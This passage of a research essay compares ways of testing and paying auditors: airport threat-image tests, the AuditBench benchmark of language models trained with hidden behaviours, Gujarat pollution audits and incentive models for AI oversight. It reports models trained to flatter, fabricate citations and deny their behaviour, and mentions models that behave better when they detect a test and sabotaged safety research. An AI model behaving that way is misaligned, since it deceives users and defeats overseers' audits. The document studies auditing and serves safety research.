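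Buser and colleagues analysed 1,184 covert tests in which the item was in a bag. Screeners found it 79% of the time. A TIP score one standard deviation above average raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half, which would take a typical screener from 79% to about 85%. They also cite an earlier study that found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another. Their own, larger study is better evidence, although it covers only one airport.

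Covert tests are a poor way to rank individual screeners, because airports can't run enough of them. The study included an average of about 2.5 tests per screener over four years. At that pace, it would take more than a century to reach 80 tests per screener.

Comparing results from different covert tests is also risky. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that US screeners failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal Homeland Security test in 2015. The European screeners missed only 21%, but this doesn't show that they were better, because the result depends heavily on how well the testers hide the item. At the European airport, the odds of finding an item in the most difficult tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. If a client hires a different team to test each of two auditors, the auditors' scores could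 easily differ because one team hid its planted failures better.

### Whether screeners recognise the test

Screeners know that the software tests them with planted pictures. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of these pictures and found about a third unrealistic.

If a third of the planted weapons look so artificial that everyone catches them, a screener who finds 60% of realistic weapons would score 73%, and one who finds 80% would score 87%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13, so it would take about 140 planted weapons to tell the screeners apart instead of 80. Buser and colleagues found higher hit rates for planted pictures than in covert tests, which suggests that some of the pictures were too easy.

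Screeners can also learn to recognize realistic pictures if they see them often enough. The European airport had two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, showing about 500 different weapons in total, each from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year. A screener who saw fake threats at the average rate for all four years would have seen each weapon four or five times. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in hit rates came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the pictures. An airport could find out by comparing hit rates on newly added pictures with those on old ones of similar difficulty.

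Planted weapons can also distract screeners from real ones. After the software reveals that a weapon was fake and removes it, the screener has to examine the bag again and may wrongly assume that it is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests alongside TIP, so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

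## AuditBench: testing auditors on language models with planted flaws

Airports can test screeners by planting pictures of real guns. Testing auditors of AI models in the same way requires training a flaw into a model, then seeing whether the auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treat everyone else normally, and others make up citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

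All 56 models are versions of the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Half learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model with that behaviour, and they play the role of that model. The models also differ in how firmly they avoid admitting to the behaviour, so each of the 14 behaviours has four versions. In scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, all 56 showed it more strongly than the original Llama.

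The auditor is also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the audited model, usually with one extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then narrows its findings to at most ten suspicions. A second AI model, instructed to reject vague suspicions, checks whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran 16 audits of every model with each set, or 896 audits per set.

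### How often the auditor succeeded

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Some tools helped a lot and others did harm:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes fragments of text, and the audited model continues them | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations, and the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
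| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model in the first row matters more than the technique. When the auditor had to write the text fragments itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, and in two thirds of those audits it never used the tool. The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the auditor then followed these false leads.

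Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool found about 85% of the behaviours planted with documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies that it found about 31% of those planted with conversations. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% in the easiest of the four groups of models to 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

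These rates are less precise than 896 independent audits would give, because each behaviour was audited 64 times. If audits of the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.4, the formula for related prompts shows that the 896 audits carry as much information as about 34 independent ones. The margin of error on the 35.5% is then about 16 percentage points instead of 3. Comparisons between tools are more precise, since every tool was tested on the same models.

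### One right guess in ten

An audit counts as a success if any one of the ten suspicions is right. Suppose auditor E lists ten different suspicions, each with a 3.55% chance of being the planted behaviour, while auditor F lists a single suspicion with a 35.5% chance. Both succeed 35.5% of the time and get the same score, but a company that wanted to fix its model would much prefer F's report.

The 14 behaviours are now public, so an auditor could name ten of them in every audit without examining the model and succeed 71% of the time (10/14), which is better than the best tool. The researchers' auditor was not given the list, but the list may be in the training data of newer AI models. Anyone who reuses the benchmark to rank those models as auditors should therefore add unpublished behaviours.

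Mistakes by the model that checks an auditor's list of suspicions matter more when the list is long. If the model had a 1% chance of accepting each wrong suspicion, independently of the others, an auditor whose ten suspicions were all wrong would still succeed 9.6% of the time.

### What the score tells a client about false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and auditors are told this in their instructions. The success rate is therefore a hit rate, with no matching false-alarm rate. The scoring does not penalise an auditor that would report ten flaws in a sound model. Auditors are even asked to list close to the maximum number of suspicions if the evidence supports that many. For human auditors who take the same test, the hit rate may also be inflated, because people overlook more targets when targets are rare.

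A model with no planted flaw can itself cause false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed an unmodified model to name its goals, and it often invented some. A judge matched 9% of its answers to a secret wish for users to become attached to the model and 6.5% to self-promotion, both of which are among AuditBench's planted behaviours.

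In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors who were told to expect sabotage in half the cases did barely better than chance at telling which research had been sabotaged.

Adding models without planted flaws to AuditBench would be fairly easy, but the original Llama would not be enough. An auditor could learn to recognise the side effects of extra training and report a flaw whenever they appeared. The models without flaws should therefore get as much extra training as the flawed ones, but on harmless material.

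### Grading the credence in each suspicion

AuditBench already asks the auditor to note how confident it is in each suspicion, but the score ignores the answer. A client could instead require a credence q, the probability that the suspicion is true, and grade it with a version of the Brier score. The plain Brier score would not work, because every suspicion adds a penalty and an auditor would do best to list none. The client can fix this by measuring the improvement over someone who gave the suspicion no credence at all. The auditor then gains 2q − q² points if the suspicion is true and loses q² if it is false. If the auditor believes that the probability is p, the expected gain is

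$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2,$$

which is highest, at p², when q = p.

This rule separates E from F. If both report honest credences, F's expected score is 0.355², or 0.126 points per model, and E's is 10 × 0.0355², or 0.0126. An auditor with E's ten suspicions who claimed to be 90% sure of each would lose about 7.5 points per model on average. On a sound model, every suspicion is false and loses q² points, so the rule penalises confident false alarms without a separate score for them. An auditor loses almost nothing by reporting a weak suspicion with a low credence, which is useful to a client who wants to hear about weak suspicions.

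An auditor could list the same suspicion ten times in different words and score points each time, so someone has to merge the duplicates. An auditor may also report a real flaw and get no credit because it doesn't match the planted behaviour. In the first version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data had taught many of the models to continue past the end of their answer and write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this flaw in 20.3% of the 11,060 audit transcripts they scanned. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments.

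The same scan flagged other odd behaviours, so the researchers sampled about 17,000 more answers from the affected models. The behaviours recurred less than 1% of the time, and the researchers concluded that they were probably chance events. A client could use the same method to check suspected flaws that nobody planted.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Planted flaws can also help a client estimate how many natural flaws an audit has missed. Software testers had this idea in the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits it to H. D. Mills and compares it to the way biologists count fish by releasing marked ones and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

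Suppose that a client plants 20 flaws in a program. A tester finds 15 of them, along with 6 natural flaws. The tester's hit rate on planted flaws is 15/20, or 75%. If natural flaws are just as easy to find, the 6 are about 75% of all the natural flaws, so the total is

$$\frac{6}{15/20} = 8,$$

and about two are still in the program. If natural flaws are only half as easy to find, the hit rate on them is 37.5%. The estimate then doubles to 16, and the number still in the program rises from two to ten. Nothing in the results of the test would tell the client which answer is right.

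The 1977 report acknowledges the problem. It says there was little hard data, but the general impression was that any tester would soon find some errors and consistently miss others. A tester then effectively samples only the easier errors, so the estimate covers only those. The report suggests sorting errors by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each category, which helps if people can judge an error's difficulty once they have seen it.

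Another version of the method needs no planted errors. Two testers search the same program separately, and the client counts the errors both found. If one finds 20 and the other 25, with 5 in common, the second tester has found a quarter of the first one's errors. This suggests that the second tester's 25 are about a quarter of all the errors, for a total of about 100. With 4 in common the estimate would be 125, and with 6 it would be 83, so it is imprecise when the counts are small. It also has much the same weakness as peer prediction, because if both auditors find only the easy flaws, their findings will overlap a lot and the client will conclude that few flaws are left.

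AuditBench's detection rates leave the total number of natural flaws very uncertain. Suppose an auditor with the best tool finds six natural flaws in a set of models. If natural flaws are like those planted with documents, which this tool found 85% of the time, the models have about 7 in total. If they are like those planted with conversations, the models have about 19. Both estimates would be too high if any of the six were false alarms.

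If the auditor finds no natural flaws, the formula gives zero whatever the hit rate, but a client can still estimate how many flaws the auditor could have missed. Suppose the hit rate is 75% and results are independent. If there were three flaws, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.25³, or 1.6%, so three or more are unlikely. If natural flaws are half as easy to find, the hit rate drops to 37.5%, and the client can rule out only seven or more with similar confidence, because the chance of missing all seven would be 3.7%.

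### The dispute over win rates

Six months before AuditBench came out, AI researchers argued about whether such tests were a sound measure. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed that people who develop auditing methods should see their job as raising the success rate of AI auditors on a standard set of test models. Marks works at Anthropic and later co-authored AuditBench. Marks argued that someone who designs a new training algorithm can measure whether it beats the old one, but people who work on making AI systems behave as intended have no such measure. They therefore argue about which approaches are working, defer to a few prominent figures and struggle to tell newcomers what to do. AI auditors make a common measure possible because researchers can run them on the same model repeatedly, whereas a human team knows the answer after its first audit.

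Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare quantitatively with old ones. For example, nobody could have specified in advance which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve. He wanted young researchers to try to understand misaligned AI better than anyone else, and feared that they would instead optimise someone else's inevitably poor measure.

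Marks agreed with Ngo that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", but replied that Ngo had given no specific reason to think this one was bad. Solving a problem that nobody else can solve is also good evidence of understanding, as it was for the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Ngo's objection is stronger against using win rates to direct a whole field than against using them to choose an auditor. A client can compare two auditors without a scientific revolution, though the test models do need to resemble the real ones.

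Fabien Roger thought the value lay in building good test models, and that running AI auditors on them added little. Roger expected a given method to succeed on a given model either almost always or almost never. On that view, a tool matters if it solves a kind of case that nothing else could, and raising an auditor's success rate from 50% to 60% hardly matters. Marks agreed that building the models was the hard part, but took gradual improvements more seriously.

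AuditBench's results partly support Roger. With ordinary chat, the auditor identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. In one group of models, it recognised hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits, but in 14 when it had a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. It found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 audits with ordinary chat and in 41 with the summaries of earlier tests, although those summaries lowered its overall success rate. An average success rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws the builders chose, so a client would learn more from separate results for each flaw.

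Ryan Greenblatt broadly supported the proposal, but worried most that the test models would differ from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply talking to them works well, but Greenblatt did not expect this to work on the most worrying AI systems. Greenblatt also pointed out that a tool might help an AI auditor only by making up for the auditor's lack of persistence, and so be of little use to people, who could just try harder.

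Good test models also take a long time to build. Marks estimated that an earlier one, built to study a single hidden objective, had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's work, about 30% of it spent developing the planting method. Marks expected another of similar quality to take 1.5 to 3 months. At that pace, one person would take 10 to 20 years to plant the 80 flaws needed to tell a hit rate of 80% from one of 60%. AuditBench's largely automated methods are much faster, but its 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours.

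### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) supports Greenblatt's worry that test models may mislead. The researchers planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four techniques that examine a model's internal activity.

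How easy a quirk was to detect depended strongly on how the model had been trained. The most realistic method repeated a stage of the developer's original training with some of the data altered, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. For two of the four techniques, quirks in these models were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to detect. Quirks were also hard to detect in models that had learned them from another model's answers. One technique identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in those models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Mixing ordinary data into the training, which should make a planted quirk more realistic, had no consistent effect.

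A gap of that size would make the error-seeding estimate too low. If the detection rate for natural flaws were lower than the rate for planted ones by the same ratio, 16.3 to 41.1, the client who calculated 8 natural flaws should have calculated about 20. However, these models had only about a billion parameters, and AuditBench's most successful tools work from a model's answers instead of its internal activity, so the gap could be quite different for those tools.

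Planting can also damage a model in ways that natural flaws would not. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published test models that follow a hidden rule when they give yes-or-no advice, such as whether to buy a car. Their general chat quality was 14% below the original model's, and their written reasoning was noticeably different. Retraining them by another method planted the same rules with less damage. The paper lists AuditBench among the projects that reported only how often their models show the planted behaviour. However, Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their corrected models for side effects. These kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions, but sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

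Wang and colleagues planted three biases in models that answer medical questions and found that damage to a model did not always make its flaw easier to find. Among models that gave Asian patients lower doses, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among models that diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis too readily, those that had kept more of their chat quality revealed less. A client therefore cannot assume that the hit rate on planted flaws is an upper limit.

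None of these experiments included a flaw that had arisen by itself, so they show that the method of planting matters, but not which method produces flaws most like natural ones. Marks had already called for tests on natural flaws, and thought it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence about auditing methods came from planted ones. One suggestion was to give auditors models whose flaws became known after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. An AI auditor trained since then may have read about the case, which would spoil the test. An auditor's hit rate is also probably higher on known flaws than on those everyone has missed, because somebody has already managed to find the known ones.

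## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: random checks, and what to pay auditors for

Planting flaws tests whether auditors can find them, but not whether auditors will report what they find when the audited company is paying them. AI companies have agreed to pay their own safety auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors of polluting factories had the equipment and training to measure pollution, but many reported false readings.

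Gujarat's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, the dirtier ones have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the regulator, which can disqualify auditors who lie. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

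### The experiment

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random to come under new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the existing ones. The researchers assigned each plant in the first group an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced.

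In the first year, accuracy had no effect on pay. In the second, the researchers added a bonus. For each pollutant p, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of backcheck readings, which gives a difference δ. They averaged δ over six water measures and three air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{water}}\delta_p + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{air}}\delta_p\right).$$

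An auditor whose readings all match the backchecks gets a Δ of zero. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

In this formula, errors in opposite directions cancel, so an auditor who overstates one air pollutant by a standard deviation and understates another by the same amount gets a perfect score of zero. This is a weakness if the client wants to catch careless work. But pollution varies from week to week, so two honest readings will differ, and averaging the signed differences removes much of this noise. The formula therefore works better for detecting auditors who consistently underreport pollution, which was Gujarat's main problem.

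### False reports before and after

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also backchecked plants under the old rules. The clearest results are for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit and that 73% of all plants were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The backchecks found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were just below it.

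The table compares auditors' readings with backchecks over all pollutants:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings that auditors put within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Extra share that auditors put just below the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Average gap between audit and backcheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new rules eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance by changing how auditors behaved, not by attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. A client who had ranked these firms by their honesty under the old rules would have learned little about how they would behave under the new ones.

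Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the overall reduction to 0.11.

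The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. These plants also risked the harshest response if an auditor reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. An honest audit will therefore do little for safety if nobody acts on it.

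### Which part deserves the credit

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But when the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules, which Duflo and colleagues take as evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. At about the same time, however, the researchers drew a new random allocation of auditors and showed each auditor how the formula graded their first-year readings, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

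The bonus alone was also too small to make honesty profitable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been measuring nothing would have to spend another 26,000 rupees per audit to do the work properly. An honest auditor in the top half would then keep 26,500 of the 52,500 rupees, while one who made up the readings would keep all 35,000 rupees of the lowest payment. In the first year the gap was wider because everyone received 45,000 rupees, yet auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution. The most likely explanation is that they feared losing future work or their licence if a backcheck exposed them.

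Higher pay alone would probably not have worked. Audit firms that worked under both the old and new rules had the extra income throughout, but were more honest only under the new rules. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

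Another report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a parallel trial in which retired staff of the regulator helped raise the number of official inspections from about two a year to about four. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly.

The trial lasted only two years, and backcheckers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. Plants also knew when auditors would visit and could run their filters harder on those days, much as an AI model might behave better when it detects a test.

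### Why nobody had to wait for a disaster

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney or drain, so the regulator did not need to know whether the pollution had made anyone ill. False reports were also common enough that a single backcheck could expose a dishonest auditor. An auditor took about seven readings at an average plant and, under the old rules, falsely reported about two of them as within the limit.

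Backchecks of yes-or-no verdicts are much less useful when flaws are rare. Suppose a team audits 15 systems a year, the client backchecks three of them, and 1 system in 1,000 is flawed. The client will backcheck a flawed system about once every 333 years. Until then, an auditor who passes every system without looking will agree with every backcheck.

Checking readings can expose an auditor who invents them, even when nothing is wrong, because an invented number will seldom match a real one. A client worried about rare flaws should therefore ask for both a verdict and results that someone else can reproduce, such as how often a model refuses a given set of requests. Repeating those tests shows whether the auditor ran them, but not whether they would have revealed a dangerous flaw.

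### Rewards for finding something rare

Could a client pay for correct verdicts instead? Suppose that the truth about each system eventually comes out, and that the client pays the auditor

$$S\,\big(1-(q-x)^2\big),$$

where S is a stake of $1 million and (q − x)² is the Brier score of the auditor's stated probability of a flaw. A perfectly informed auditor always states the right answer and receives the full million. An auditor who does no work and recites the base rate π loses, on average, the following share of the stake:

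$$\pi(1-\pi)^2+(1-\pi)\pi^2=\pi(1-\pi).$$

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this is $999, the most that skill or effort can add to an auditor's expected pay.

Real auditors would gain far less. An auditor with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f flags a share P = πh + (1 − π)f of all systems. If the auditor then states honest probabilities, the expected gain over reciting the base rate is

$$S\,\frac{\pi^2(1-\pi)^2(h-f)^2}{P(1-P)}.$$

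The last column of the table is for an auditor who flags 80% of flawed systems and 5% of sound ones:

| Base rate | Gain from perfect information | Gain for the imperfect auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250,000 | $144,000 |
| 1% | $9,900 | $1,020 |
| 0.1% | $999 | $12 |

In the last row, only 1.6% of the imperfect auditor's flags are correct, so after a flag the auditor can honestly raise the stated probability only from 0.1% to 1.6%, which hardly improves the score. If an inspection costs $1,000, this auditor would need a stake of about $86 million per system to break even on it.

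This contract also pays nearly every auditor almost the full stake. An auditor who always reports the base rate loses $1 on each sound system and $998,001 on each flawed one. Nearly all of the incentive to work comes from the second loss, so the contract in effect imposes a very large fine for missing a flaw.

### Fines that auditors cannot pay

A client could charge such a fine directly and pay an ordinary fee. Let c be the cost of a proper inspection, and v the chance that a missed flaw later comes to light. An auditor who skips the inspection saves c. In return, the auditor risks a fine F that an inspection would have avoided, which happens if the system is flawed, the inspection would have found the flaw and the miss comes to light. The auditor does better to inspect only if

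$$F > \frac{c}{\pi h v}.$$

The fine for a missed flaw must exceed $25 million to make inspecting worthwhile for the auditor if an inspection costs $10,000, 1 system in 1,000 is flawed, inspections find 80% of flaws, and half of all missed flaws come to light. Careful auditors would sometimes have to pay the fine too, because they miss a fifth of the flaws. This would cost them an average of $2,500 per audit, so they would need a fee of at least $12,500.

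Few auditors have $25 million. An auditor with $5 million can't lose more than that, whatever fine the contract sets. Skipping an inspection saves this auditor $10,000 and adds an expected loss of only $2,000. Even if every missed flaw came to light, the expected loss would be $4,000, so no fine could make inspecting the cheaper choice.

Limited assets also help careless auditors win business. An auditor with $5 million in assets who never inspects anything expects to lose $2,500 per audit in fines and can profit from a $3,000 fee. If the client chooses by price, this auditor will undercut careful competitors, as cheap auditors did in Gujarat.

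The client can reduce the fine needed by making misses more likely to be discovered. Planting a known flaw in about 6% of the systems would lower the necessary fine to $200,000. If the client backchecked a fifth of all audits and could always tell whether the auditor had done the work, a fine of just over $50,000 for skipping it would be enough.

### Bonds and insurance

With a bond, the auditor deposits the money in advance and forfeits it if a missed flaw comes to light. Regulators already use bonds with polluters, and in the year before the Gujarat experiment, about 3% of the plants had to post one against their future environmental performance. A bond prevents an auditor from spending the money or going bankrupt before the fine is due, but the auditor still has to raise the money. At 5% interest, tying up $25 million costs $1.25 million a year. Spread over 20 audits, that is $62,500 each,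 over six times the cost of the inspection the bond is supposed to encourage. A bond of $200,000, combined with planted flaws, would cost only $500 per audit.

Insurance can cover a fine that an auditor can't afford, but it weakens the incentive to inspect. An auditor whose insurer pays the whole fine loses nothing by skipping inspections, unless the insurer finds out and raises the premium. In the example, the fair premium on a fine of $25 million is $2,500 per audit for a careful auditor and $12,500 for one who never inspects. The $10,000 difference equals the cost of an inspection, so charging each auditor the fair premium would restore the incentive to inspect.

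To set premiums, the insurer has to know which auditors are careful. Suppose it covers 1,000 auditors who each do 20 audits a year. It can expect about 2 claims a year if all the auditors are careful and 10 if none are. The insurer could learn a lot about the industry as a whole from the number of claims, but almost nothing about any single auditor. It would need its own backchecks or planted flaws, although it would have a strong financial reason to pay for them. Insurers also have limited assets and could not cover the worst catastrophes.

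The client can also threaten to take away future work. This threat works like a bond that the auditor doesn't have to raise in advance, but it is worth only as much as the auditor expects to earn from that work. An auditor who makes a profit of $100,000 a year would lose at most $1 million over ten years. That would have been more than enough in Gujarat, where a backcheck could easily expose a false report, but it is far too little when the auditor has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of being caught, as in the example above.

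### Paying for catches

These calculations treat flaws as random, but companies can also choose how careful to be, and may choose differently if they know their auditor is lax. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this for AI companies racing to develop a new system. A company that neglects safety works faster but risks a disaster, and if an auditor catches it, the auditor or the government slows it down. The model focuses on cases where companies left alone would neglect safety even though society would prefer them not to.

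Each auditor first decides whether to be careful or careless. Careful auditors earn one unit less, because good tools and staff cost money. In the main example, careful auditors catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, and careless auditors never do. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has and then chooses how to behave. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart in advance, so a flat subsidy would not make anyone more careful.

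Bova and colleagues compare two other ways for the government to pay. A "bounty incentive" pays auditors for each unsafe company they catch. A "vigilant incentive" pays every auditor, but takes the money back if it turns out that the auditor missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, auditors end up with these profits:

| What the companies do | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
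|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut corners | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Cut corners only if the auditor is careless | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The outcome depends on the second row. Companies behave well when the auditor is careful, so a careful auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. Being careless is then more profitable, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A bounty above 1.67 units makes careful work profitable in the first row, but no bounty is large enough in the second, because there is nobody to catch. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful auditor keeps the payment because there was nothing to miss, while the careless one loses it. Any payment above one unit, the extra cost of being careful, therefore makes careful work more profitable.

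Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, the auditors became careless and the companies behaved as if there were no audits. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors were careful. As the third row shows, once companies are safe out of habit, a careless auditor keeps the full payment and saves the cost of good work. Auditors then drift back to carelessness until some companies notice.

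*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the published version, calls bounties "adversarial incentives" and reports that mixing them with vigilant incentives only makes the vigilant ones less effective. It distinguishes these bounties from the bug bounties software companies offer, because those companies want to find their own bugs and nobody punishes them for the results. It also warns that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty. If clients rank auditors by how many unsafe companies they have caught, an auditor who deters every company from unsafe behavior will rank last.

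### Assumptions behind the result

This is a theoretical model with no data on real auditors, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that companies can see how careful their auditor is before they decide how to behave. If they could only guess, some would mistake a careful auditor for a careless one and misbehave, and the auditor would catch them and collect a bounty. Companies can probably see a lot, including which tests an auditor runs and which experts it hires, but they are unlikely to know everything.

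The other is that the government always discovers what a careless auditor missed. Suppose instead that it discovers a miss with probability v. A careless auditor then keeps the payment g with probability 1 − v, so being careful pays only if

$$g - 1 > (1-v)\,g, \quad\text{or}\quad g > \frac{1}{v}.$$

If only a tenth of misses are discovered, the payment must be over ten times the cost of careful work. This is the earlier formula for fines without π and h, and with the cost of careful work set to 1. In the model, every company with a careless auditor cuts corners, and the presence of a careful auditor is enough to prevent this. If flaws arise by accident in 1 system in 1,000 whatever the auditor does, π returns to the formula and the payment becomes impractically large again. Vigilant incentives are much better suited to deliberate corner-cutting than to rare accidents.

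The model also leaves out collusion, although Bova and colleagues acknowledge that an AI company might reward a lenient auditor with more than any government would pay. Gujarat provides some indirect support for vigilant incentives. Auditors there also received full pay for a clean report as long as the backchecks agreed with it, and they did not lose income when the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

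### Sending a random share to a judge

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in the training of AI models. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides which answers to check. In the basic setup, the auditor earns a reward *r* for each wrong answer it catches and loses an amount *a* for each check. Neither model sees the other's choice before making its own. If false alarms carry no extra penalty, a share *a/r* of the answers are wrong in the only equilibrium. If fewer were wrong, the auditor would lose more from checking than it gained and would stop, and if more were wrong, it would check every answer.

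A reward of ten times the cost therefore leaves one answer in ten wrong, and reducing that to 1 in 1,000 takes a reward of 1,000 times the cost. Doubling the solver's penalty for a wrong answer halves the amount of checking in equilibrium and leaves the share of wrong answers unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards as training goes on, because the models may never settle at this equilibrium.

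They also propose a procedure for questions whose answers nobody can check automatically. The auditor reads every answer and flags those it believes are wrong. A judge, which could be a person or a debate between AI models, then checks all the flagged answers and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random draw takes place after the auditor has decided, so neither the solver nor the auditor knows in advance which unflagged answers will be checked. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both can lose reward, so the auditor can't avoid penalties by never flagging anything.

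Suppose the auditor flags 500 of 10,000 answers and the judge also reviews a random 5% of the other 9,500, or 475 answers. If the judge finds 4 of those wrong, each stands for 20 unflagged answers, which gives an estimate of 80 missed errors. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 40. It also depends on what the judge considers wrong, so it leaves out errors the judge can't recognise.

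Random review gives every wrong answer some chance of reaching the judge, but the solver can still benefit from wrong answers if the penalty for rejection is too small. Suppose 5% of answers are reviewed at random, and the judge rejects 90% of the wrong answers it sees and 5% of the right ones. If the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the penalty must be at least about 1.8 times what the solver gains from a wrong answer. If the auditor flags nothing, the penalty must be at least about 24 times the gain, because the judge sees only the randomly reviewed answers.

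Agarwal and colleagues have not tested this procedure. Their main experiments used programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer is right. With adjustable rewards, the share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. These results come from a single training run for each method, and the solver trained with adjustable rewards also declined to answer more often.

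The procedure would also tend to miss rare errors. If 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged answers in the example were wrong, the judge would have a 62% chance of finding none among the 475 it reviewed. The client could review more answers or plant some wrong ones, as airports do with weapons.

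## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: how they are judged in 2026

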